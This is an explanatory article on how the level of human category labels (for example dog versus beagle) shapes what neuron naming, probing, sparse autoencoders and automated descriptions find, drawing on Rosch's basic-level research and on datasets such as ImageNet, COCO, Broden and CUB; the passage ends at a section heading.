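# How the granularity of human category labels shapes what interpretability methods find

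## What are category levels, and what do interpretability methods look for?

The labels "beagle", "dog", "mammal" and "animal" are all correct for a photograph of a beagle, because every beagle is a dog, every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal. Each label is broader than the one before it. A taxonomy is a hierarchy of categories linked by "is a kind of", and a label's granularity is how broad or narrow it is within that hierarchy.

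Most people who see the photograph will say that it shows a dog. Dog is at what psychologists call the basic level, the middle level of a taxonomy, at which people most readily name things. Categories above it, such as mammal and animal, are superordinate, and those below it, such as beagle, are subordinate. Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2019), in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, give apple as the basic level between Granny Smith and fruit, and hammer as the one between maul and tool. They also point out that in a deep taxonomy, dozens of categories may apply to a single picture, with no logical reason to prefer any of them. Anyone who has to pick one label therefore needs a reason other than correctness.

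Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks, which do arithmetic on long lists of numbers. To make the numbers intelligible, researchers attach human words to them. A typical result is "this neuron detects dogs". The word "dogs" sits at one level of a taxonomy, and researchers constantly have to choose which level to use. A different level might have produced a different result, or none. This matters a good deal if people want to rely on such descriptions to judge whether an AI system is safe.

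### WordNet, and why depth is not the same as level

Many image datasets borrow their taxonomy from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet groups words into synsets, sets of synonyms that each stand for one meaning. A word can have several meanings. For example, ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, lists beagle as a type of hound, dog and software in its entry *en beagle (n)*. WordNet therefore puts different meanings in separate synsets and links each synset to broader and narrower ones.

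In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) place one synset under another if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". Someone who hears that a friend has bought a collie called Rex doesn't need to ask whether Rex is an animal or has hair, because collies inherit the properties of dogs, dogs inherit those of canines, and so on up the hierarchy. In the same way, a photograph labelled beagle can also be labelled dog and animal, but the breed can't be inferred from the label dog.

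The best-known dataset that uses WordNet's categories is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images. According to *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), ImageNet's categories are WordNet nouns, and the 1,000 classes in its widely used competition version are leaf nodes, which have no categories below them in the tree.

The basic level can't be found by counting a fixed number of steps down from the top of WordNet. Miller and colleagues place it only "somewhere in the middle", and the chains of categories differ in length. Categories of persons run three or four levels deep, while artefacts can run six or seven, as in the chain from roadster through car and motor vehicle up to artefact. Shetland pony is at the bottom of eleven levels, most of them technical terms that few people use, such as equid and odd-toed ungulate. Depth in WordNet therefore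 depends partly on how many distinctions specialists have named in a given domain.

A single category can have two depths. The documentation of Wn, a software library for reading WordNet and similar databases, shows both paths from dog up to entity, the root of the noun tree. One takes 13 steps and passes through canine, carnivore and mammal. The other takes 8 steps and passes through domesticated animal but not mammal. The sequence beagle, dog, mammal, animal is therefore a simplification of WordNet's structure, though a harmless one for most purposes.

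ImageNet inherits all this. Park, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition*, count between 5 and 19 levels above its classes and report that 30% of the classes have more than one valid path to the top. They also note that categories at the same depth can differ greatly in breadth, as teddy and conveyance do. Measuring from the bottom of the tree works no better. Wang and Cottrell (2015), in *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, set out to identify the basic-level categories among the 1,860 in the competition version of ImageNet. They found dog at height 5, fish at height 9 and wolf at height 2, so no rule about height would pick out all three. Instead, they asked crowd workers to sort every category as subordinate, basic or superordinate, settled some of the disagreements by hand, and ended with 308 basic-level categories. They concede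 that not everyone will agree with the list.

WordNet does not mark which of its categories are basic. Mills, Bond and Levow (2018), in *Automatic Identification of Basic-Level Categories*, roughly estimate that about 1,620 are, extrapolating from a hand check of 250 candidates. WordNet has about 117,000 synsets, so if the estimate is even close, the categories that people find most natural are a small fraction of the total.

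Experts also disagree about particular cases. Mills and colleagues follow the psychological literature in treating car as basic and vehicle as superordinate. Park and colleagues, who set out to rebuild ImageNet around the basic level, give vehicle and dog as examples of it. Because machine learning papers can use "basic level" differently, it helps to check which categories the term covers in each one.

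Another difficulty is that many nouns seem to belong to none of the three levels. Mills and colleagues' examples include violence, proportion and defalcation (the misuse of entrusted money). The psychological work dealt mainly with physical objects and living things, but many of the concepts that matter for AI safety, such as deception, are more like violence. Deception may lack an obvious middle level at which most people would name it, though it can still have broader and narrower kinds, and one can still ask whether a label is too broad or too narrow for it.

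### Four ways to attach words to a network's insides

When a network processes a picture or a passage of text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A unit is anything inside the network that gives one number per input. The simplest unit is a single neuron, but researchers can also build units by combining neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not any unit or human label matches it. Researchers can observe units directly, but they have to infer features.

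One method names neurons using a concept dataset, a collection of inputs in which people or models have marked which named concepts are present. The researcher runs the dataset through the network, records where each neuron is strongly active, and compares those places with the places where each concept appears. Each neuron gets the name of the concept that fits best, if the fit passes a cutoff. The makers of the dataset choose the category level when they write the list of concepts, possibly years before anyone builds the network. If the list contains "dog" but no breeds, a neuron that is active only for beagles will be named a dog neuron, or go unnamed if it overlaps too little with dogs as a whole. If the list contains breeds but not "dog", a neuron for dogs in general will get the name of some breed or go unnamed.

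Probing starts with a human label instead. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict that label. To build a dog probe, a researcher gathers inputs with and without dogs, records the activations for each, and fits a simple rule, often a weighted sum with a threshold, that separates the two groups. If the rule also works on new inputs, the activations contain enough information to tell dogs from the alternatives. The category level being tested depends on the label and, less obviously, on those alternatives. If every picture without a dog shows a truck, a "dog probe" can score perfectly by separating animals from vehicles. If the pictures without dogs show wolves and foxes, a probe with the same name needs information much more specific to dogs.

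Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Choosing a broader or narrower category does not help, because no sensible category contains those four things and little else. Their suggested explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons and spreads each feature over many neurons.

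A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In symbols, it approximates an activation vector **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁(**x**)**d**₁ + *f*₂(**x**)**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ(**x**)**d**ₙ

Here **b** is a fixed offset, each **d** is a direction in the space of activations, and each *f* is a non-negative number that gives the strength of that direction for a given input. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and strength. Training brings the sum close to **x** while penalising the total of the strengths, so that most of them are zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues call the latents "features", as much of the literature does. Reserving "feature" for a property the network represents allows for the possibility that a latent does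 not match such a property.

That training uses no human labels, but the researcher still influences which level of category an SAE finds by choosing *n*, the size of the dictionary, and the weight of the penalty. For one layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries. A small dictionary may have to cover all dogs with one latent, whereas a large one has room for a separate beagle latent. As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents can replace a broad one (feature splitting), or the broad latent can remain but stay silent on cases that a narrower one covers (feature absorption). Someone chooses a level again after training, when they look at the inputs that activate a latent most and write down what those inputs have in common.

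Describing 131,072 units by hand is impractical, so researchers often use a language model. They show it a sample of inputs, mark how active the unit was on each, and ask for a short text that says what the unit responds to. This text is called an automated description, and the method works for neurons as well as latents. The model doesn't choose from a fixed list, so it can write "beagles", "hunting dogs" or "pets". Human choices still influence the description through the wording of the request and, above all, through the sample. If every picture in the sample shows a beagle, then beagle, dog, mammal and animal all fit, and only pictures on which the unit was inactive could rule out the broader words. When the sample doesn't settle which word is right, the model may follow the naming habits in its training text, most of which people wrote.

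### What "this unit detects dogs" could mean

In such a result, "level" can refer to three different things. The level of representation is the level at which the network makes and uses a distinction. The level of the unit is how broad a range of inputs activates the isolated unit. The level of description is the breadth of the label someone gave the unit.

These need not agree. Imagine a network that distinguishes every breed of dog and uses the breed in its later computations. An SAE with a small dictionary finds a latent that activates on beagles, bloodhounds and other hounds. A language model then labels the latent "dogs" based on a sample of its strongest activations. The representation is at the level of breeds, the unit at the level of hounds, and the description at the level of dogs. Each stage is reasonable on its own, and the description is loosely true because everything that activates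 the latent is a dog, but a reader could wrongly expect the latent to respond to poodles.

The gap can also exist when the description is accurate. Wang and Cottrell count 118 subordinate categories under dog in ImageNet. A network could represent each of the 118 and have no general feature for dog, and a probe could still detect dogs almost perfectly by adding up the evidence for the breeds. Researchers sometimes do this kind of addition openly. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) summed networks' predictions for the fine ImageNet categories within each of 16 everyday categories, in order to compare the networks with people, who name things at the everyday level. In that case, the researchers clearly supplied the broader category. With a trained probe, it is much harder to tell whether the network or the probe combined the breeds.

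On a more sceptical view, "the level at which the network represents dogs" may not refer to anything definite. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They remain agnostic, but they take the recurrence of similar features across different models as a sign that features have some existence beyond any one model. If the sceptical view is right, a unit and its description still have levels, and the most we can ask of the description is that it predict the unit's behaviour.

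When a researcher writes that a unit detects dogs, the sentence establishes only the first of the three levels, the level of description. Finding the level of the unit requires testing inputs that separate neighbouring labels. A poodle tests whether the unit detects dogs or only hounds, and a wolf or a cat tests whether it detects something broader than dogs. Finding the level of representation also requires knowing what the rest of the network does with the information. Bricken and colleagues make this a condition of a good decomposition, requiring that the effects of changing a latent's value on later layers be consistent with the account of when the latent is active. A latent that deserves the name "dog" should affect what the network does with poodles as well as beagles.

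## Why do people name things at a middle level?

People's habit of naming things at the basic level can carry over into descriptions of networks, so the reason for the habit matters. If people say "dog" only because the word is short and common, the basic level reflects little besides English. But if they say it because dogs form an unusually useful group, a network that learns from pictures of the same world might represent that group too.

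### Attributes, movements, shapes and names

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, defended the second view. They started by observing that attributes come in clusters. For example, a creature with feathers is more likely to have wings than a creature with fur is. They predicted that the basic level would be the broadest level at which members of a category still have a lot in common. Most of their twelve experiments used nine taxonomies: musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture, vehicles, trees, fish and birds. Each had three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair.

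In the first experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of things from their names. Each student saw names from only one level, and 20 students saw each name. An attribute counted if at least six of the 20 listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. Furniture ended up with no attributes. Table, lamp and chair averaged 7, and narrower kinds of each averaged 7.8. The list for chair included legs, a seat and a back, and the list for kitchen chair had nothing further. Narrower names added more for vehicles. Vehicle had 1 attribute, car, bus and truck averaged 11.7, and narrower kinds such as sports car and city bus averaged 16.8, so the second increase was about half the first.

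Another 200 volunteers described the muscle movements they make when they use each object. The experimenters counted a movement only if at least four people gave the same movement of the same body part at the same point in the sequence. By this count, people share only one movement for furniture in general, but they sit down on chairs in much the same way, and basic-level items of furniture averaged 11.7 shared movements. Subordinate items averaged only slightly more, at 12.3.

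Both of these experiments relied on words, so the next one compared shapes. The team traced the outlines of 64 pictured objects, four from each of 16 categories such as shirts, cars, cats and chairs. They scaled the outlines to the same size, laid one over another and measured the overlap. In 15 of the 16 categories, members overlapped more with each other than with other members of the same superordinate category, so a shirt matched another shirt better than it matched shoes, socks and trousers. Narrowing the category further, say from chairs to kitchen chairs, increased the overlap much less. The team also blended pairs of outlines. Students correctly named 78% of the blends of two objects from one basic category. When a blend combined, for example, a shoe and a shirt, they identified it as clothing no better than chance unless they could still make out one of the objects.

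In a further experiment, 45 students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later, and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. They confirmed basic-level names fastest, in 535 milliseconds on average, compared with 591 for superordinate names and 659 for subordinate names. The subordinate names included phrases as long as "cross-cutting hand saw", which may account for some of the delay.

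When students had to name pictures, 1,595 of their 1,618 answers were at the basic level. Which other pictures they saw made almost no difference. Some students saw one picture from each taxonomy, so "musical instrument" would have been enough to identify the guitar. Others saw all 54 pictures, including two kinds of guitar that only a subordinate name could separate. Both groups wrote "guitar". Word frequency doesn't explain this, because the superordinate word was more common in written English than the basic one in nine of the 15 cases that Rosch and colleagues could check. Ignorance of the narrower names doesn't explain it either, at least for artefacts, because a follow-up test showed that students knew nearly all of them.

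Two other results suggest that the preference goes beyond the vocabulary of American students. Three-year-olds had to pick the two pictures out of three that showed "the same kind of thing". They were right 99% of the time when the matching pair shared a basic category, such as two cats, and 55% when it shared only a superordinate category. American Sign Language informants reported established signs for 90% of the basic-level artefacts and fruits, compared with 33% of the superordinate categories and 8% of the subordinate ones.

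Rosch and colleagues expected oak, trout and sparrow to be basic, because anthropologists who studied how people classify plants had found natural groupings at the level of oak and maple. But for the students they tested, the basic level was one step higher, at tree, fish and bird. The students gave 10 attributes for tree, an average of 11 for maple, birch and oak, and 11.5 for narrower kinds such as silver maple. The counts for birds and fish also changed little from level to level. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that city dwellers don't know what distinguishes an oak from a maple. They noted that English has many single words for kinds of tree, bird and fish but few for kinds of chair or shirt, which suggests that its speakers once paid more attention to the differences between kinds of plants and animals.

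### From cue validity to category utility

If the middle level is special because of how attributes cluster, we should be able to calculate which level it is from the attributes. Rosch and colleagues proposed cue validity, the probability P(c|f) that something belongs to category c given that it has feature f. For example, the cue validity of wings for "bird" is the probability that a winged thing is a bird.

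Cue validity, the probability that something with a given feature belongs to a category, always favours the broadest category available. Every bird is an animal, and bats and bees have wings too, so a winged thing is more likely to be an animal than a bird. For any feature and any pair of nested categories, the probability for the broader category is at least as high. *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) credits this objection to the psychologist Gregory Murphy. Rosch and her colleagues had anticipated it in a footnote, which said that the cue validity of a whole category is a sum over the attributes its members have in common, not a probability, and can exceed 1. On that definition, furniture scores badly because its members have almost no attributes in common. This avoids the logical problem, but the score then depends on how many members must share an attribute before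 it counts as common, which has to be decided separately.

The reverse probability, P(f|c), or the probability of a feature given the category, usually favours the narrowest category rather than the middle one, because we can be more confident that a robin flies than that a bird does. When Corter and Gluck multiplied the two measures for nine basic categories from the 1976 study, the product wrongly favoured the superordinate category in seven.

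Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, started instead from what a category is for. Their measure, category utility, is the improvement in a person's guesses about a thing's features when they learn its category. Their later paper gives newspapers as an example. Suppose 60% of newspapers have a picture on the cover, and someone guesses "picture" 60% of the time, since people in guessing experiments tend to match their guesses to the frequencies. They will correctly predict a picture for 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of newspapers. If they learn that the paper is a tabloid, and 90% of tabloids have cover pictures, the figure rises to 81%. A third of newspapers are tabloids, so the average gain is a third of 0.45, or 0.15. All newspapers use black ink, so that feature adds nothing. In general,

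CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

where the sum covers every feature in the population, including those that no member of c has. The factor P(c) rewards broad categories, because a label that rarely applies rarely helps. The term P(f|c)² rewards narrow ones, whose members are more predictable.

A small example shows how the two pull against each other. Take eight equally common kinds of thing: beagles, poodles, Siamese cats, Persian cats, kitchen chairs, rocking chairs, kitchen tables and coffee tables. They form four basic categories (dog, cat, chair and table) and two superordinate ones (animal and furniture). Suppose that each superordinate category has one feature found in all its members and nowhere else, each basic category has three such features, and each of the eight kinds has one. Two features then have a probability of 1/2, twelve have 1/4 and eight have 1/8, so

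Σ P(f)² = 2 × (1/2)² + 12 × (1/4)² + 8 × (1/8)² = 1.375

A dog certainly has the animal feature and the three dog features, and has an even chance of the beagle feature and of the poodle feature. The squares add up to 4 + 2 × (1/2)² = 4.5. Dogs make up a quarter of the population, so

- CU(dog) = 1/4 × (4.5 − 1.375) = 0.78
- CU(animal) = 1/2 × (2.75 − 1.375) = 0.69
- CU(beagle) = 1/8 × (5 − 1.375) = 0.45

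The middle level wins, but only because of where the features are. The table shows what happens when they change.

| Features unique to each superordinate category / basic category / kind | Superordinate | Basic | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 / 1 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 1 / 3 / 4 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.78 |
| 1 / 3 / 23 | 2.06 | 2.84 | 2.86 |
| 3 / 1 / 1 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

The second row represents someone who has learned three more features of each kind. The lowest level rises by 72% and the middle level by 36%, but the middle level stays ahead. The lowest level overtakes it only when each kind has 23 features of its own. In the last row, most of the features belong to the superordinate categories, and the broadest level is highest. A city student who knows a lot about trees but almost nothing about maples is roughly in this position.

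Which items are included matters as much as their features. Without the four pieces of furniture, seven features per breed are enough for breeds to score higher than "dog" and "cat". If only the dogs remain, "dog" applies to every item and so scores zero, and one feature per breed is enough. Rosch and colleagues wrote that two lengths of Phillips screwdriver could be basic categories if the whole universe consisted of very short Phillips screwdrivers. They thought this might describe a specialised machine but not a human mind. An image classifier trained only on dog breeds would be such a machine.

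The best evidence on how well category utility predicts what people do comes from invented categories, where the experimenter controls the features and nobody has met the names before. Murphy and Smith taught people three levels of names for made-up tools. People were fastest at the middle level (678 milliseconds, against 723 for the lowest and 879 for the highest), and Corter and Gluck calculated that this level also had the highest utility (0.47, against 0.30 and 0.31). Hoffmann and Ziessler built three hierarchies of eight drawings each, with the features arranged differently in each hierarchy. People were fastest at the top level of the first, the middle level of the second and the bottom level of the third. Category utility was highest at those same levels in the second and third hierarchies, but the top two levels tied in the first. A fuller version of the formula, which also counts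 what people learn from hearing that something is *not* in a category, ordered the levels correctly in all three.

For natural categories, the formula's success depended on how the population was defined. Using the attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments, Corter and Gluck found that all nine basic categories scored higher than the levels above and below them. However, they had treated each superordinate category as the whole population, and a category that includes everything scores zero by definition. When they added an invented contrasting category to each population, the formula correctly identified five of the nine as basic. They suspected that this test was too harsh, because the invented category shared no features with the real one. When they gave it two of the features of fruit, the formula again identified apple and peach as basic, but not grapes.

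The formula also treats all features as equally important, but people don't. Tversky and Hemenway gave parts a special role. On their account, the basic level is the most specific level at which categories still differ in their parts. Dogs share a set of parts that chairs lack, whereas a beagle and a poodle have the same parts in different shapes and sizes.

### Experts and other cultures

One of the students in the 1976 study had been an aeroplane mechanic. He listed far more attributes for aeroplanes than anyone else and pictured them from below, engines first, while others pictured the top or the side. He seemed to find kinds of aeroplane worth telling apart, as most people do with cars and buses.

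Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested this idea on 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group acted as novices in the other's subject. Outside their own subject, the experts listed many more new features for "dog" or "bird" than for particular breeds or species, much as Rosch's students would have. In their own subject, they listed almost as many new features at this lower level as at the basic level of "dog" or "bird". Their extra knowledge was mostly about particular breeds or species, and much less about dogs or birds in general.

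Experts also used more specific names in their own subject, giving subordinate names for 57% of the pictures there and 21% in the other subject. Bird experts used names like "robin" or "sparrow" 74% of the time, while dog experts named the breed only 40% of the time. Tanaka and Taylor's explanation is that birdwatchers mostly identify species, whereas dog experts train, groom and breed dogs, often of only one or two breeds. Evidently, people who know the differences between categories don't always use the specific names, but they are more likely to if they need the distinction regularly.

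Verification times fit the same pattern. When the label matched the picture, bird experts took 635 milliseconds to confirm a specific kind of bird, such as a robin, and 616 to confirm that it was a bird. For dogs, they took 731 milliseconds to confirm the breed and 638 to confirm that it was a dog. So in their own field they confirmed the lower level about as fast as the basic level, but not clearly faster, which is roughly what the formula predicts if experts mainly add features at the lower level.

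Whether this counts as a change in the basic level depends on the definition. If the basic level is whatever level people find easiest to use, it changes with expertise, and a person can have more than one. Tanaka and Taylor prefer to define it as the broadest level at which things look alike and share many attributes. That level doesn't change, since spending 20 years with dogs doesn't make a beagle and a poodle any less alike. On this view, experts gain easier access to the subordinate level. Johnson and Mervis (1997), in *Effects of Varying Levels of Expertise on the Basic Level of Categorization*, also found that experts prefer to identify things at a more specific level. For choosing labels, the definition based on ease of use is more useful because it predicts which words a given group of people will produce.

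Whole communities can differ in the same way. Tanaka and Taylor cite fieldwork among the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico, who usually say "oak" where American students would say "tree". Tzeltal children learn the names of particular plants before broader ones. The preference for "tree" in the 1976 results therefore seems to reflect most city dwellers' limited experience with trees.

People may also name things at one level and reason about them at another. In *Does rank have its privilege?*, Coley, Medin and Atran (1997) studied inductive inference, the step from a fact about some members of a category to a conclusion about the rest. They asked 15 Itzaj Maya aged between 54 and 80, and a group of Americans from the Midwest, questions such as whether a disease that one kind of oak can catch could affect all oaks, or all trees. Both groups favoured the level of oak and robin for these inferences, despite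 very different ways of life and knowledge of plants and animals. For the Americans, this was lower than the level at which Rosch's students named living things. *Knowledge, expectations, and inductive reasoning within conceptual hierarchies* (2004) also distinguishes the best level for inference from the basic level, and separates what people know about a category from what they expect its members to share. A person who can't describe an oak may still assume that oaks are alike in ways a botanist could explain. The word that comes most easily to someone therefore doesn't reliably show the level at which they would generalise.

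### Seeing the animal before the dog

Rosch and her co-authors also claimed that people *recognise* things at the basic level first and work out the broader and narrower categories afterwards. This claim has held up less well than the findings on naming.

Some of the exceptions fit the theory behind category utility. Tanaka and Taylor describe experiments in which people confirmed "penguin" faster than "bird", presumably because penguins share so few features with other birds. In other experiments, people confirmed a superordinate category as fast as a basic one if the object appeared in a suitable scene.

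Results with very brief pictures are harder to reconcile with an advantage for the middle, or basic, level. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System*, flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds, and people could still say with high accuracy whether they contained an animal. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, used this kind of task, called ultra-rapid categorisation, and found that people detect an animal faster than they detect a bird or a dog. Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object Categorization*, made healthy people answer very quickly and found them more accurate with broad categories than with basic ones. They also studied patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean, and found that broad distinctions survived better. On their account,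 information about the broad category becomes available first, but information about the basic category then builds up faster and overtakes it.

Mack and Palmeri (2015), in *The Dynamics of Categorization*, replied that the result depends partly on the method. In ultra-rapid experiments, people usually look for the same category, such as "animal", many times in a row, so they can prepare for it. When Mack and Palmeri changed the target category at random from one trial to the next, the advantage for broad categories disappeared. They confirmed that very short exposures favour broad categories and longer ones favour the basic level, but concluded that neither level has a fixed priority.

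These experiments don't contradict the naming results. Someone can detect an animal slightly before they know it is a dog and still say "dog", because by the time they speak they know both, and the narrower category is more useful to the listener. But the experiments undermine any argument that a distinction must come early in visual processing because people find it natural to name.

### Emotions, events and deception

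Nearly all of this evidence concerns things that can be photographed, and Rosch and colleagues limited their claims accordingly. Two of their four original criteria, similar shapes and similar movements, don't apply to categories such as causality or democracy. They can fail even for a physical object with an abstract use. People handle a cheque as they would any small rectangle of paper, and those movements have nothing to do with what a cheque is for. Only the most general part of the theory might carry over, namely that people favour categories whose members have much in common with each other and little with outsiders. The researchers suggested that this could help explain how people divide experience into events.

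Later work gives some support to this. Rifkin (1985), in *Evidence for a Basic Level in Event Taxonomies*, argued that events have a basic level too. Shaver, Schwartz and colleagues (1987), in *Emotion Knowledge*, had people sort 135 emotion words by similarity and found a middle layer of a few categories, such as love, anger and fear, that each cover many finer terms. Tanaka and Taylor say that only the looser definition of the basic level, based on what people find easiest to use, can include cases such as emotions and personality traits.

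For social categories, the preferred level also depends on how well people know the person being categorized. Tanaka and Taylor cite research suggesting that people tend to think of someone they know well as an individual rather than as a member of an ethnic group. Expertise may also work differently for abstract categories. Murphy and Wright found that expert clinical psychologists had *less* distinct diagnostic categories than counsellors and undergraduates, the opposite of what happened with dog and bird experts. Tanaka and Taylor could not tell whether this was due to the particular categories studied or to something about abstract categories in general.

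"Deception" and "threat" belong to this less studied group. Calculating category utility for deception would require a population of statements and a list of their features. The relevant features are things like what the speaker believes and what they want the listener to believe, and two observers could easily disagree about whether a statement has them. In ordinary English, "lie" might be the basic-level word, with deception above it and white lie below, much as chair sits between furniture and kitchen chair. But bluffing and misleading by omission don't fit under "lie", and there is no obvious everyday word for the second. A middle level is even harder to identify for "threat", which covers a spoken warning, an approaching animal and a weakness in a computer system. These have few features in common beyond the possibility of harm. Finding out whether people share a middle level for such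 categories would require attribute lists and naming experiments like those for chairs, with people who agree on what counts as an example.

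## At what level are labelled concept datasets written?

A method that names units from a concept dataset can use only the words in that dataset. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) says that concepts at a different level of granularity "may be ignored". It therefore matters how people chose the words, and most of them were trying to train image classifiers or study human vision, not to label neurons.

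### How the makers chose their words

COCO is a collection of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, decided to use only "entry-level" categories, the labels people commonly use when describing objects. They collected 272 candidates from an earlier dataset, lists of frequent words, and children aged 4 to 8 who named every object they could see. The co-authors chose 91 categories by vote and released object outlines for 80 of them.

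The entry level is nearly the same as the basic level, except that an unusual member of a category can have its own entry-level name. For example, most people call a robin a "bird" but a penguin a "penguin". *From Large Scale Image Categorization to Entry-Level Categories* (Ordonez, Deng and colleagues, 2013) describes an early method for finding such names automatically. The method starts from a narrow WordNet category and considers the broader ones above it, favouring words that are common on the web and penalising distance from the starting point. It therefore names *Grampus griseus* "dolphin" rather than "animal".

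ADE20K has about 25,000 pictures of scenes. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes how one expert annotator outlined and named everything in them, adding a label whenever something new appeared. This produced 3,169 labels, of which 2,693 were for objects and for background such as sky and grass, and 476 were for parts. The labels came with a hierarchy of parts, in which a rim is part of a wheel and a wheel is part of a car. It had no "is a kind of" links, so *Open Vocabulary Scene Parsing* (2017) added them by matching the labels to WordNet, with crowd workers checking or choosing the matches.

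In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined ADE20K with four other datasets to make Broden, a dataset for naming neurons. It has 584 object labels, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, but the paper elsewhere gives 1,197 concepts, presumably because some words fall into more than one group. The team excluded 29 overly general words, such as "machine" for a car, and ignored distinctions of position, so "left front cat leg" became "cat" and "leg". They also dropped any label with fewer than ten sample images, which affects narrow categories most.

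To build ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, the organisers first picked WordNet categories at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that no class may be an ancestor of another, although some classes have narrower categories in the full ImageNet. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the total to 120 breeds.

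Two specialist datasets have finer labels. CUB covers 200 kinds of bird in 11,788 images, and the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) counts 327 attributes and parts among its labels. iNaturalist uses photographs that amateur and professional naturalists upload. Its 2017 release covered more than 5,000 species. The 2021 release covers 10,000 and gives each species' biological classification from kingdom to species.

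THINGS and Ecoset come from researchers who study human vision. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019), in *THINGS*, started with about 40,000 words that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and kept the 8,671 nouns that scored at least 4. They then removed places, human roles, fabrics, many parts and words that were too general, such as "equipment". After merging synonyms and separating different meanings, they had 3,228 concepts. They showed a picture of each to at least ten people and dropped 1,374 concepts that people didn't name as expected, which left 1,854. For 706 of the dropped concepts, people had used a broader word, such as "bird" for a blue jay.

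Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, chose Ecoset's 565 categories by how often their nouns occur in American film and television subtitles and how concrete people find those nouns. They wanted categories that matter to people, and complained that ImageNet-1k has 120 dog breeds but no category for humans.

### One sparrow, seven label sets

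Suppose a photograph shows a clay-coloured sparrow on a wooden fence. The table gives the words each dataset offers for it.

| Dataset | Words for the bird | Words for the rest of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | bird | none |
| Broden (with ADE20K) | bird, and parts such as head and leg | fence, wood |
| ImageNet-1k | none that fits; house finch and brambling come close | picket fence, chainlink fence |
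| CUB | clay-coloured sparrow, and attributes such as wing colour | none |
| iNaturalist | the species, and every rank above it up to animal | none |
| THINGS | whichever names people gave in the naming test | none, as each picture has one label |
| Ecoset | bird | none, as each picture has one label |

ImageNet-1k has dozens of bird classes but no "bird" class, because its classes can't overlap and "house finch" is already one of them. It also has no "dog" class, because it includes individual breeds. COCO has the opposite problem, because its only bird label, "bird", covers both ostriches and sparrows.

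COCO, ImageNet-1k and CUB all lack a plain "sparrow" label, although the bird experts in Tanaka and Taylor's study usually used names like that. If a unit responded to sparrows in general, COCO's only bird label would be too broad and each of CUB's sparrow labels would be too narrow.

### Do everyday datasets use the basic level?

COCO's labels are close to basic-level categories. "Dog", "chair" and "car" are standard examples of that level, but "dining table" and "wine glass" are a step below "table" and "glass".

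The Ecoset paper calls all 565 of the dataset's categories basic-level. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) used Ecoset's labels to judge whether a model had named something at the basic level. However, the list includes "man", "woman" and "child", which are kinds of person. Word frequency is also a doubtful guide to level, because Rosch and colleagues found that the superordinate word was often more common than the basic one. Ecoset's labels are probably a fair approximation, but a frequency count can't show that people would choose those words for the pictures.

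Hebart and colleagues say explicitly that they did not restrict THINGS to basic-level concepts, though it has acquired the same reputation. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, for example, describes its concepts as basic-level categories. But even without places, human roles and abstract words, THINGS has more concepts than the roughly 1,620 basic-level categories that Mills and colleagues estimated for the whole of WordNet. Unless that estimate is much too low, many THINGS concepts must be above or below the basic level.

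### How far below it are the specialist ones?

All 200 of CUB's categories fall under "bird". Many are two steps below it, with a word like "sparrow" or "wren" in between, but the categories aren't all at the same level. A list of CUB's files hosted by LLNL, a US national laboratory, includes "Sayornis", which is a genus rather than a species. Labels can also be more specific than species. NABirds, another bird dataset, records sex and age as well, and Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* counts 10,131 NABirds images labelled "male" and 1,163 labelled "female".

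CUB labels both the species of each bird and attributes such as wing colour. Birds of many species can share a wing colour, so a unit that responds to one may match that attribute much better than it matches any species.

iNaturalist is the exception to the pattern, since it supplies broad labels as well as narrow ones. But they follow biology and not everyday speech. Birds are a class, dogs are a species or subspecies depending on the authority, and trees don't form a biological group at all. A researcher who wanted everyday names from iNaturalist would have to pick a different rank for each kind of animal, and couldn't get "tree" from any rank.

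### Why one dataset can mix several levels

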